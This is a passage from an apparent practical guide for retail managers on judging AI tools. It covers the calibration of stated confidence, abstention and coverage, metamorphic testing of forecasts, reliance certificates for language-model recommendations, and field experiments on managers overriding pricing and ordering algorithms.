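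*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models carry an internal signal that tracks their accuracy well, but that the confidence they state is almost unrelated to that signal. Stated confidence is especially uninformative in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with three to nine billion parameters, when asked for a percentage, give a figure near the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

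Software can also label a number "confidence" when it is not the probability of being right. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, audited five models that choose from a fixed list of options without writing text. For one emergency department patient, a model gave probabilities of 0.896 for "immediate", 0.061 for "urgent" and 0.043 for "non-urgent", but returned a "confidence" of 0.632.

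Delaunay worked out where that second number comes from. In four of the models it is

confidence = 1 − H / ln K

where K is the number of options and H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over them. The fifth model uses another formula, which for the same three probabilities would give 0.844. A hospital with a rule to act above 80% "confidence" would act on one figure and not on the other, although the probabilities behind them are identical. Neither is an estimate of how often the model is right. A buyer should therefore ask for the definition of any confidence field, and build the calibration table from the probabilities.

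How well a model's probabilities are calibrated also depends on how they are obtained. On a set of deliberately misleading sentences, a general language model that wrote its probabilities as text had an average calibration gap of 0.378. The gap fell to 0.144 when Delaunay took the probabilities from the weight the model gave to the first word of its answer. For the audited models with at least four billion parameters, the gap was between 0.030 and 0.087. Many chat products show only written probabilities.

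### How well language models judge their own answers

Michael and colleagues found that, across their six sets of questions, models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. Their confidence was too high on hard logic puzzles, where they got 58.6% right, and for most models it was too low on science trivia and reading comprehension. Correcting the stated probabilities based on easy questions would therefore make them less accurate on hard ones.

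More recent models vary widely. ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each, and asked for the probability that each answer was right. A person who guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 did worse.

| Model | Right answers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 |
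| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was right more than twice as often as a random guesser but scored far worse, because it so often gave wrong answers a high probability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave correct answers about equally often, but a manager could learn much more from Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated probabilities. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same generation, though several older models beat Flash-Lite.

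The researchers wrote the questions to expose particular weaknesses, for example by asking for the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book, so the scores do not estimate performance on business questions. The human comparison used one volunteer, who had a minute per question. The test also predates the current leading models.

A harder and more recent test shows that a strong model's stated probabilities can still be far off. For *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra in August 2026 to list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, for which it put its chance of success at 50% or more. They removed 13 that turned out to be already solved or badly stated, and the model worked on the remaining 87 until September.

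| Average stated chance | Problems | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 42 | 2 | 4.8% |
| 62.1% | 19 | 1 | 5.3% |
| 72.4% | 17 | 3 | 17.6% |
| 82.5% | 8 | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90.0% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Solving nine open problems is remarkable, but the stated probabilities implied that about 54 would be solved. Their Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from stating 50% every time. Someone who knew the overall success rate and stated 10.3% every time would have scored 0.093.

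The figures were still useful for choosing where to start. The model solved four of the 17 problems with a stated chance of at least 75%, compared with five of the other 70. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher stated chance than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time. That 71% is a rough estimate because there were only nine successes, and two of them shared one argument while three shared another.

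The way the researchers built the list probably widened the gap. The model chose the problems, and selecting those with the highest estimates favors overestimates. A chain that asks a model for its ten best new product ideas, with a chance of success for each, should also expect inflated percentages. It can use the order of the list as a hint and discount the percentages heavily.

The commercial director can't build a calibration table for the choice between two brands, because a table needs cases with known right answers, as Vardi and Sedoc note. The director could test the model on 50 questions that the finance department can answer, such as which of two shops had the higher margin last year. That would show how often the model is right on such questions when it gives a probability of 90%. But the choice of brand is much harder, and models tend to be overconfident on hard questions. As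 a separate test, the director can reword the question and check whether the recommendation changes.

### When a tool declines to answer

A tool that isn't sure can abstain, which means giving no answer. Abstention makes a tool's accuracy easy to misread. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) separates two measures. With C right answers and W wrong ones out of N questions,

accuracy on answered questions = C / (C + W)

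coverage = (C + W) / N

A tool that answers only five of 100 questions and gets all five right has 100% accuracy on the questions it answers, but 5% coverage. If a supplier quotes only the accuracy, a buyer can't tell that the tool left 95 questions unanswered.

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, shows how differently two leading models make this trade. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68% right and has a net score of 46, so it gets about 22% wrong and answers the remaining 10% only partly or not at all. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54, and its published figures imply that it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong and leaves about 37% partly or wholly unanswered.

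Gemini 4 Carbon's policy is better for buyers when a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, but Claude Fable 5.1's is better when the harm is less than about half that, perhaps because somebody will check the answer anyway.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, reported that only three models had a net score above zero, the highest being 4.8. The 2026 version is harder because the firm removed questions that had become too easy.

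A new version of a model can also change how often it declines to answer. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when it has no documents to consult. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score. A chain used to the older model declining questions would see more mistakes after the upgrade, even though the new model can answer at least as many questions correctly.

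A model that declines to answer obscure factual questions may still answer requests that leave out something essential. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) describes medical questions from which researchers had removed necessary clinical information. Every model tested, including GPT-5 (2025), abstained in fewer than 40% of cases. A manager who forgets to mention that a shop is closed on Sunday therefore can't count on a warning that the information is missing.

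People also respond when an adviser gives no advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. One group saw "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions, while the other always got advice. On the last two decisions, both groups got the same kind of advice, and the researchers recorded how often people switched to the recommended option.

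Among the roughly 30% who rated their own financial skills highest, 53.3% switched with an adviser that sometimes abstained and 38.2% with one that never did. Among everyone else, the shares were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The self-rated experts seem to have found constant advice tiring. But when the first adviser abstained, the second recommended a particular good option, even if the person had already chosen an equally good one. Some of the difference may therefore come from irritation at needless advice.

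The adviser abstained at random and all of its advice was sound, so accuracy doesn't explain why the experts became more willing to follow it. A tool that withheld advice on the wrong cases might gain their trust just as easily. To find out whether a tool abstains on the right cases, the chain can ask the supplier to log the answers the tool withholds. If 12% of the displayed recommendations turn out to be wrong and 45% of the withheld ones would have been, the tool is abstaining on the right cases. If both figures are about 20%, the abstentions only give managers more work.

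## Testing a tool by changing its inputs

A behavioural test changes a tool's input in a known way and checks whether the output responds as it should. It requires no access to the model's code and no outcomes, so a manager can use it without waiting the months it takes to fill a calibration table. For example, a shop manager with an order due tonight can't yet know how much yoghurt customers will want tomorrow, but does know that cancelling tomorrow's yoghurt promotion shouldn't raise the forecast. The manager can remove the promotion from the tool's input and see within a minute whether the forecast rises.

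### Relations in place of right answers

Software testers usually compare a program's output with a known right answer. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a method for programs whose answers are hard to check. One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points. On a large map, a tester can't easily tell whether a route is the shortest. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest return trip must be the same length. If the route passes through a third point, the shortest distances for the two legs must also add up to the total. In the paper, a faulty program gives a distance of 34, which looks plausible until the tester checks the return trip and the two legs.

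Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, give the general form:

if R_in(x₁, x₂), then R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here f is the program, x₁ the original input and x₂ the changed one. R_in is the relation between the inputs ("the same day, without the promotion"), and R_out is the relation that should then hold between the outputs ("the forecast is no higher"). If R_out doesn't hold, at least one of the outputs is wrong, provided the tester chose a relation that should hold. If R_out does hold, both outputs may still be wrong. For example, a program that gave 34 for every route would always pass the return-trip test.

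According to *Bug or not Bug?* (2023), people choose these relations by hand, which takes a deep understanding of both the program and the problem it solves. A shop manager knows a lot about the problem, in this case selling yoghurt, but little about the program.

The method can find faults that a comparison with past outcomes misses. In *Metamorphic Testing of a Deep Learning based Forecaster* (2019), Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues applied 19 relations to a tool already in business use that predicts failures in computer systems. The tool had undergone the usual check of forecasts against actual values, but the relations revealed eight unknown problems. The researchers also planted 44 errors in a similar forecaster, and the relations revealed 29 of them.

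### A test sheet for the ordering tool

The chain should run these tests on a copy of the tool, so no trial order reaches a supplier. It should change one thing at a time and try each change on perhaps 20 combinations of product, shop and day.

| Change | What should happen | What a failure could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same request | The order stays the same, or nearly so | Each order is partly down to chance |
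| Rename shop 12 as shop 73, with the same records | The order stays the same | The tool treats the shop's number as information about demand |
| Cancel tomorrow's yoghurt promotion | The yoghurt forecast falls | The promotions calendar isn't reaching the model, or the model has learned the effect wrongly |
| Raise the yoghurt price by 10% | The yoghurt forecast falls or stays the same | The model has learned from busy periods when prices were also high |
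| Remove the weather forecast | The tool gives a warning and the order changes modestly | The tool reads a blank as 0 degrees |
| Enter a temperature of 210 degrees | The tool rejects the figure or gives a warning | A typing error can go straight into an order |

Repeat runs on unchanged inputs come first because they show how large a difference must be to be meaningful. Many tools give identical answers until the supplier refits the model, and refitting can involve some randomness. Dwarakanath and colleagues refitted a similar forecaster ten times on unchanged data. Nine of the forecasts for one case were between 64 and 84, and the other was 33.

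They proposed treating any result outside a range of 63.4 to 81.6 as a sign of a fault. That range is too narrow for judging a single run, because it describes the uncertainty in the average of the ten unchanged runs, two of which fall outside it. A simpler check is to compare a result with the full range of the unchanged runs. If nothing has changed, the next run has a 2/(n + 1) chance of falling outside the range of n earlier runs, which is 18% for ten runs and 5% for 39.

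The last test matters because one bad figure can greatly distort a result. In an example from the same paper, changing one of five data points from 32 to 3,200 lowers the correlation between two series from 0.98, almost perfect agreement, to −0.13.

The promotion test also shows what the tool would forecast without the promotion, which a SHAP chart can't. That is still only the model's forecast. If past yoghurt promotions mostly fell on bank holidays, the model may treat the extra holiday sales as an effect of the promotions, and its forecast for a bank holiday without a promotion will be too low. A trial is a better way to find out what customers would do.

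### Surprising results that are correct

A failed test is a reason to ask the supplier about the result, because the tool may be right and the manager's expectation wrong. For example, cancelling a promotion on one brand of yoghurt should raise the forecast for its rivals, but it may also raise the same brand's forecast for the following week, because customers won't have stocked up.

When the price goes up, the correct order can rise even though forecast demand falls. Suppose a pot costs the shop £1 and sells for £2, so a wasted pot and a missed sale each cost £1. The best order then meets demand on half of all days. If demand averages 100 pots and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, that order is 100. At a price of £3, a missed sale costs £2, so the shop should meet demand on two thirds of days. If average demand falls to 95, the best order is about 95 + 0.43 × 20 = 104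 pots. The order correctly rises by four pots although the forecast falls by five, so the test sheet applies the price check to the forecast and not to the order.

The tester can also make a mistake. If the tool uses the shop's number to look up past sales, and the tester changes that number in one file but not in the others, the tool can't find the shop's past sales. The order will then change even if the tool is working properly.

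Extreme inputs test extrapolation, which is forecasting outside the range of the training data. Suppose yoghurt has always sold for between £1.50 and £2.50. A model that forecasts sales of 140 pots minus 20 for every pound of the price gives a sensible 100 pots at £2 and an absurd −260 at £20. A decision tree that treats all prices above £2.40 alike gives the same forecast at £20 as at £2.50. Either model could still be accurate at £2.10. The chain should therefore ask the supplier for the range of each input in the training data and keep most tests within it. A test at £1 is worth running if the chain is planning a £1 promotion, and a strange forecast would be a good reason to set that week's orders by hand.

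Delaunay notes that deleting parts of an input can also take a model outside the range of its training data, where it may behave erratically. So if the recommendation changes a lot when the weather forecast is removed, that doesn't prove the tool normally relies heavily on the forecast.

### Rewording a question for a language model

Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations for software that handles language. Most require the same answer after a harmless change, such as a synonym or a typing error, while others require a different answer after a change such as adding "not". They ran about 561,000 tests of 36 relations on GPT-4 and two other models, all now old, and the models violated the relation in 18% of tests on average. In one case, GPT-4 had to judge whether a description of a man playing implied that he was performing. It correctly answered that this was unclear, but after a paraphrase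 it answered yes.

When the researchers checked 937 failures by hand, only about 60% were real faults. False alarms are hard to avoid because automatic rewording can change a text's meaning. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the testing software, reports a share of false alarms between 0% and 70%, depending on the relation and the task. A manager who sees an answer change should therefore first reread both questions to check that they mean the same thing.

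Adding a second question to a request can change the answer to the first. Delaunay tested this on the five models that choose from a fixed list. In the smallest, asking two questions together changed between 11.7% and 22.4% of the yes-or-no answers. In a larger model from the same series, it changed at most 0.2%.

The most accurate model isn't always the most stable. *SO-Arena* (2026) compares 18 such models. Most usually kept their answer when only the order of the options changed, but the two with the highest reliability scores, which are partly based on this stability, ranked sixth and eighth for performance.

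### The reliance certificate

Vardi and Sedoc combined such checks into a "reliance certificate" for a single recommendation between two options. It rates the recommendation's warrant, meaning how widely the model's behaviour supports relying on it. After getting the model's first answer, they took four steps:

1. Repeat the question. They asked it ten more times in the same words, with the model set to allow its answers to vary.
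2. Reword it without changing the decision. They swapped the order of the options, asked which was worse instead of better (so the answer should switch), did both at once, and replaced a word with a near-synonym.
3. Narrow the context. They generated eight more specific versions of each question. A question about managers might become one about HR managers.
4. Widen the context, or move to a related one. They generated eight more versions, which for managers might include employees in general or HR employees.

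A recommendation fails a step if it reverses even once. It has no warrant if it reverses when the researchers repeat or reword the question, conditional warrant if it first reverses in a narrower context, and basic warrant if it reverses only in a wider or related context. If it never reverses, it has strong warrant.

The commercial director could apply this test to the choice between two brands. Suppose the director first asks whether the chain should invest in its budget or premium range, and the model recommends premium.

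| Step | Example of a question | Answers that still favour premium |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | The original question | 10 of 10 |
| Reword | "Which range should we not invest in?" | 4 of 4 |
| Narrow | "Which should we choose if the money has to pay back within a year?" | 5 of 8 |
| Widen | "Which should a food retailer choose?" | 7 of 8 |

The recommendation is justified only under some conditions. If all three reversals in the narrower contexts involve a quick payback, the director has learned that the choice depends on how soon the company needs its money back. The original question didn't specify this, and the board can answer it without the model. If the recommendation had reversed when the director swapped the order of the two brands, it would have been no good reason to prefer either.

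The director should ask each question in a new chat with memory turned off, so earlier answers can't influence later ones. She should also write all the questions before asking any, because a director who favours premium could easily dismiss an awkward question as unrealistic once the answer was known. Vardi and Sedoc insist that whether a variation is reasonable must not depend on whether it changes the recommendation. They used automatic, generic variations so they could compare topics, but suggest that organisations add variations based on their own knowledge. Here, one might be a rival opening a discount shop across the road.

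### Evidence for the certificate

Vardi and Sedoc first checked whether their changes to the questions did what they intended. They showed 18 people a sample of 24 pairs of original and changed questions. For 23 of the pairs, a majority classified the change as the researchers had intended.

They then tested the certificate on 40 questions for which they or outside experts had set the right category in advance. For all six models, the average rating rose or held steady from the questions that deserved no warrant to those that deserved strong warrant. The trend was statistically significant for five of the six. The certificate was much less reliable on individual questions, matching the preset category only 30% to 60% of the time, depending on the model. But on questions where the experts had a preferred option, the model chose that option every time the certificate gave any warrant.

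In another test, about 21 people independently answered each of 100 everyday and professional questions. The certificate tended to give higher ratings where people agreed more, and this link was significant for six of seven models. Most of the evidence for the link came from the repeated and reworded questions and, for some models, the narrower ones. The wider contexts added little, though few recommendations got far enough for them to affect the ratings.

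The main limit of the evidence, however, is that agreement among people does not establish what is true. One question asked whether coal or solar power has the greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy. The answer is clearly coal, but the published score implies that people split 14 to 8. People could also agree on a mistake. Language models learn from what people write, so a widespread belief that premium brands are safer investments, even if false, could produce both agreement among people and stable answers from the model.

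The rating also depends on the model. One question was whether labour costs or schedule delays matter more when estimating a project's total cost. GPT-5.4 mini's recommendation got strong warrant, while the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol's got none. Across the 100 questions, the number of recommendations with no warrant ranged from 25 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 81 for the small model Llama 3.1 8B.

### How much repetition can prove

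Ten identical answers are weaker evidence of stability than they seem, just as a short clean record is in a backtest. The highest plausible probability p of the other answer is the one that makes ten identical answers in a row only 5% likely:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26

So at 95% confidence, the model could still give the other answer about 26% of the time. The director would need 59 identical answers to bring that figure down to 5%.

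The certificate's strict rule creates the opposite risk when there are many questions. Suppose a model gives a stray answer to 2% of questions, and the certificate uses 30 questions. The chance of at least one reversal is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. One reversal in 30 is much weaker evidence against a recommendation than ten in 30, so the director should look at the number of reversals as well as the category.

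Even the best models are less consistent than their scores on single tries suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and variants. Such a gap can arise because the chance of at least one error grows with each question. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four questions in a row right only about 89% of the time.

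These figures probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary questions, because the researchers built the groups from questions that at least one leading model had already got wrong. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also reports that the leading models have improved significantly over the past six months. Since 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, a manager has more reason to repeat a question when asking a model to count the gaps on a shelf from a photograph than when pasting in a table.

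### Why stability is only weak evidence

If a model recommends premium when the director lists it first and budget when the director lists budget first, the two answers contradict each other. At most one of them can be right, and the order of the list, which has nothing to do with the merits of the brands, decided which one the director saw. (If the two brands are about equally good, the reversal may just reflect that, as Vardi and Sedoc point out. The director still has no reason to follow either answer.)

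A stable answer is weaker evidence for a recommendation than an unstable answer is against it, because a model with a fixed bias will repeat the same mistake. Suppose that half of a model's recommendations are sound, and that 90% of the sound ones and 60% of the unsound ones pass the tests. Of 100 recommendations, 45 sound and 30 unsound ones pass, so passing raises the chance that a recommendation is sound from 50% to 60%. Only five of the 25 that fail are sound, so failing lowers the chance to 20%. The figures depend on these assumptions, but failing still changes the chance more than passing does as long as most unsound recommendations also pass.

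Language models can be more consistent than people without being better informed. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that people answered reworded questions about values consistently around 85% of the time, while eight of the nine models tested did so 100% of the time. Agreement from a different model is also weak evidence that an answer is right, since models tend to give the same answers. Across the 105 models in *The One-Word Census* (2026), the most common answer in each category accounted for 69% of answers on average, compared with 36% of people's first answers. For trees, 95% of the models' answers were "oak", compared with 31% of people's.

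The director can partly guard against a fixed bias by changing the request in a way that ought to change the answer. In the company's accounts, the premium range earns £1.1 million on sales of £5 million, and the budget range earns £1.2 million. The director could cut the premium margin in the request from 22% to 5%, which reduces the premium range's profit to £250,000, and leave everything else unchanged. If the model still recommends premium just as firmly, current profit probably had little to do with the recommendation. The director should then find out what the recommendation did depend on before giving any weight to the ten identical answers.

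## Human review and overrides

Even when a planning tool has passed its tests, a company may want a person to review its orders before they go to the supplier. The reviewer can accept an order or override it, which means replacing the tool's recommendation with another action. Reviewers may know something the tool doesn't, such as that there is a school fair on Saturday, or realise that a rival's closure last week has made the old sales records a poor guide. They may also care about a goal that nobody gave the tool, as did the supermarket managers who moved orders to quiet days. But reviewers also change orders that were right, so a company that counts only the errors they catch will overestimate the benefit of review.

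### When review pays

Suppose a tool is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer checks all 1,000, corrects 40% of the tool's errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its correct answers. That fixes 40 cases and breaks 45, leaving 895 right answers, five fewer than with no review. Review lowers accuracy here even though the reviewer is eight times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to override a right one, because the tool gives nine times as many right answers as wrong ones.

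If a is the tool's accuracy, r the share of its errors that the reviewer repairs and s the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils, review raises the number of right answers when

r × (1 − a) > s × a, or equivalently r / s > a / (1 − a)

The table keeps the same reviewer (r = 40%, s = 5%) and changes only the tool.

| Tool's accuracy | Repaired, per 1,000 | Spoiled, per 1,000 | Net change | Break-even spoiling rate |
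|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 120 | 35 | +85 | 17.1% |
| 80% | 80 | 40 | +40 | 10.0% |
| 90% | 40 | 45 | −5 | 4.4% |
| 98% | 8 | 49 | −41 | 0.8% |

This reviewer stops helping once the tool's accuracy passes r / (r + s), or about 89%. A review that was useful when the chain bought the tool can therefore become harmful after an upgrade, even if the reviewer works as before.

Mistakes rarely all cost the same. Suppose a tool is right in a share a of cases, and reviewers repair a share r of its errors but spoil a share s of its correct answers. If each repaired error saves B and each spoiled answer costs C, review saves money before wages when r × (1 − a) × B > s × a × C. For example, if a review of 1,000 cases repairs 40 errors and spoils 45 correct answers, with B at £100 and C at £20, it gains 40 × £100 − 45 × £20 = £3,100. At two minutes a case, the review takes about 33 hours, which costs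 £667 at £20 an hour. If B were £20 and C were £100, the review would lose £3,700 before wages. So it can make sense to check a very accurate tool for rare and expensive mistakes, such as an order with an extra zero, and to leave its small errors alone.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a related condition for yes-or-no decisions. They assume that the tool is more accurate than the reviewer and that the reviewer never changes an answer both agree on. Under those assumptions, the reviewer and tool together are more accurate than the tool alone if and only if more than half of the overrides are right. In the example above, 40 of the 85 overrides are right (47%), so the condition is not met.

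They applied their theory to seven clinical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and then decided. These figures come from the counts for two of them:

| | Knee scans | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 80.2% right | 72.9% right |
| Clinicians alone | 76.3% right | 76.9% right |
| Clinicians with AI | 77.3% right | 80.2% right |
| AI errors repaired | 203 of 306 | 1,199 of 2,865 |
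| Right AI answers spoiled | 249 of 1,242 | 424 of 7,715 |

The radiologists who read the knee scans corrected two thirds of the AI's errors but were still less accurate than the AI, because they also changed a fifth of its right answers to wrong ones. The endoscopists corrected 42% of their AI's errors and changed 5.5% of its right answers to wrong ones, much like the reviewer in the example. They were seven percentage points more accurate than their AI because it was right only 73% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, the same rates would have made them less accurate than the AI.

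In three of the seven studies, clinicians with AI did better than either clinicians or AI alone. These were the only three in which clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI. Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, so their accuracy figures don't describe real products.

### The average effect of combining people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reports the same pattern across 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95% range 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did better than people alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better.

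Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so the AI did better by itself. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

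Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also covered AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 below the better of people alone and AI alone, or 0.20 below when the researchers left out unusual experiments. Combinations did better when people and AI handled separate parts of a task, though those experiments may have differed in other ways.

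These averages use a demanding standard, since a company may not know beforehand whether its staff or its tool is better. They also mostly describe systems in which a person makes the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which made up more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis.

### Two experiments at Zalando

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of an experiment in which the online fashion retailer Zalando tested its managers' overrides by blocking some of them at random. Every week, an algorithm sets a discount of 0% to 70% for each product in each country. It uses demand forecasts at 15 discount levels to seek the highest profit, subject to a revenue target and limits on sudden price changes. Category managers, who each follow a small part of the range, can then propose a lower price. They may spot a fashion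 trend before it appears in the data, but they choose one discount for all countries rather than a separate one for each.

The researchers used the company's predictions to rank these price changes before anyone knew how they would turn out. They scored each change by subtracting the predicted profit at the algorithm's price from the predicted profit at the manager's price. Suppose a jacket costs Zalando €30. At the algorithm's price of €50, the company predicts ten sales and a profit of €200. At the manager's price of €40, it predicts 15 sales and a profit of €150. The manager's change therefore scores −€50 and ranks below a change that scores −€10.

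The first experiment covered only the worst-scoring half of the managers' changes, to limit the risk to the business. It included 32,897 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. The researchers blocked the changes on a random selection of articles (an article is one product in one country) and let the rest through. The managers did not know about the experiment. Blocking raised prices by about a third and cut sales by 65% and revenue by 60%, but raised profit on those articles by 237%.

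The researchers assigned whole clusters of similar products together to limit spillover, since shoppers may switch from a boot that becomes more expensive to a similar one that stays cheap. Roemheld and Rao (2024, *Interference Produces False-Positive Pricing Experiments*) found in simulations that such switching can exaggerate the effect of a price change by as much as 100%.

The second experiment covered the whole range, about 650,000 products in eight countries, for 13 days. This time, the researchers blocked every change on the selected articles, whatever its score. The table shows the effect on profit for articles with an approved change.

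| Changes blocked | Effect on profit | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: the half with the worst scores | +237% | Yes |
| Experiment 2: all | −12.7% | No |
| Experiment 2: the half with the worst scores | +10.5% | No |
| Experiment 2: the half with the best scores | −32.1% | Yes |

Blocking all the overrides cut profit by an estimated 12.7%, but the effect was not statistically significant. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 29% to a rise of about 4%, so the overrides may still have been valuable overall. Those with the best scores were clearly valuable, since blocking them cut profit by almost a third.

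The 237% is a poor guide to how much another company could gain. In the second experiment, blocking the same kind of low-scoring change was followed by a rise of only 10.5%, which could have been chance. The percentage is also calculated by dividing the change in profit by the size of the profit or loss expected without blocking, regardless of which it was. Huelden and colleagues split the first experiment's articles into two halves and note that one would have made a profit and the other a loss. A rise of 237% could therefore mean going from a profit of €100 to one of €337, or from a loss of €100 to a profit of €137. Fifteen days is also too short to show what the unsold clothes fetched later.

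Sorting overrides by forecast can mislead when a manager overrode the tool because its forecast was wrong. Suppose the food chain's tool forecasts demand for 40 ice creams, and a shop manager orders 120 because of the school fair. If the forecast leaves out the fair, the score counts 80 as waste, and a rule based on that score would block a useful override.

Zalando's score for overrides deserves some trust because the experiments compared it with actual profits. But the experiments covered about four weeks at one fashion retailer, where three of the four authors worked. A chain that wants to block low-scoring overrides could still allow a random tenth of them and keep checking the results.

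### Overrides at a parts retailer and at Zara

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, tested overrides at a retailer of replacement car parts. Overall, the merchants' changes to the tool's decisions reduced profitability by 5.77%. The changes raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing, but lowered it for mature and declining ones. This is probably because new products have short sales histories, so merchants are more likely to know something that the records don't show.

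A later experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite overall result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele report that merchants' changes raised profitability by 4.92% compared with full automation. These merchants adjusted the forecast that went into the stock algorithm, which still calculated the stock. A shop manager who knows about the fair could similarly raise the demand forecast and leave the tool to allow for shelf space and the cost of waste. Adjusting the input may explain the better result, though neither experiment compared the two kinds of override directly. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* reports that a model that learned from people's judgements forecast more accurately than a model whose output people adjusted.

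Being right about the direction of an error isn't enough. If the forecast is ten pots too high and the manager cuts it by 25, it ends up 15 too low. A cut helps only if it is less than twice the error. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, in their *Web Appendix*, express the same point for many forecasts at once:

new variance = σ² + τ² + 2c

Here σ² is the variance of the tool's errors, τ² is the variance of the merchants' changes, and c is the covariance between the two, which is negative when merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The changes reduce the variance only if c is below −τ²/2. At this chain, the changes added 2,361 to the variance and removed 4,130, a net reduction of about 1,770. If the merchants had made changes of the same size with half as much useful information, they would have made the forecasts worse.

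Ranked by the previous year's gross margin, the top fifth of products accounted for 97% of the gain. In the third and fourth tenths from the bottom, the merchants' changes significantly reduced profit. The chain could have used this ranking before the season began to decide where the merchants should spend their time.

In a 2008 pilot at Zara, a tool that recommended clearance prices raised revenue by almost 6%. After the company introduced it widely in 2010, managers often ignored it. IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* reports that they sometimes overrode it more than half the time, often to cut prices further or sooner, and that those who overrode it more earned less revenue. Managers were not randomly assigned to follow or override the tool, so those with harder markets may have both overridden it more and earned less.

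Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) used data from seven clearance sales to study why managers deviated from the tool's price recommendations (*Believing in Analytics*). The tool's goal was revenue, but managers were used to clearing stock quickly, and they deviated more often when a product would take longer to sell out. Each extra pricing decision raised the probability of deviating by 6.8% in countries where Zara owned the shops. Franchise managers with more prices to set showed a weak tendency to follow the tool more often.

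Zara then changed the screen twice. Showing managers the revenue figure that the tool maximised had no significant effect. Adding a reference point, so managers could tell whether the figure was good or bad, raised the share of recommendations that franchises followed by 9.5 percentage points from 46.4%. Overall revenue, the more important measure, also rose.

Overrides have mixed results in forecasting too. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies and found that people's adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products. Upward adjustments were more likely to reduce accuracy, while downward ones, especially large ones, usually improved it. They found little evidence that forecasters made good use of information the software lacked. In a conference abstract, Fildes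 and Goodwin mention optimism and a large error in the previous forecast as two poorer reasons for making an adjustment.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

One way reviewers can fail is through automation bias, the tendency to take mental shortcuts when a machine gives advice and so miss its errors. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes flight simulations in which faulty advice about ice led experienced pilots to make dangerous decisions. It also describes a study in which radiologists missed cancers after seeing incorrect output from a detection system.

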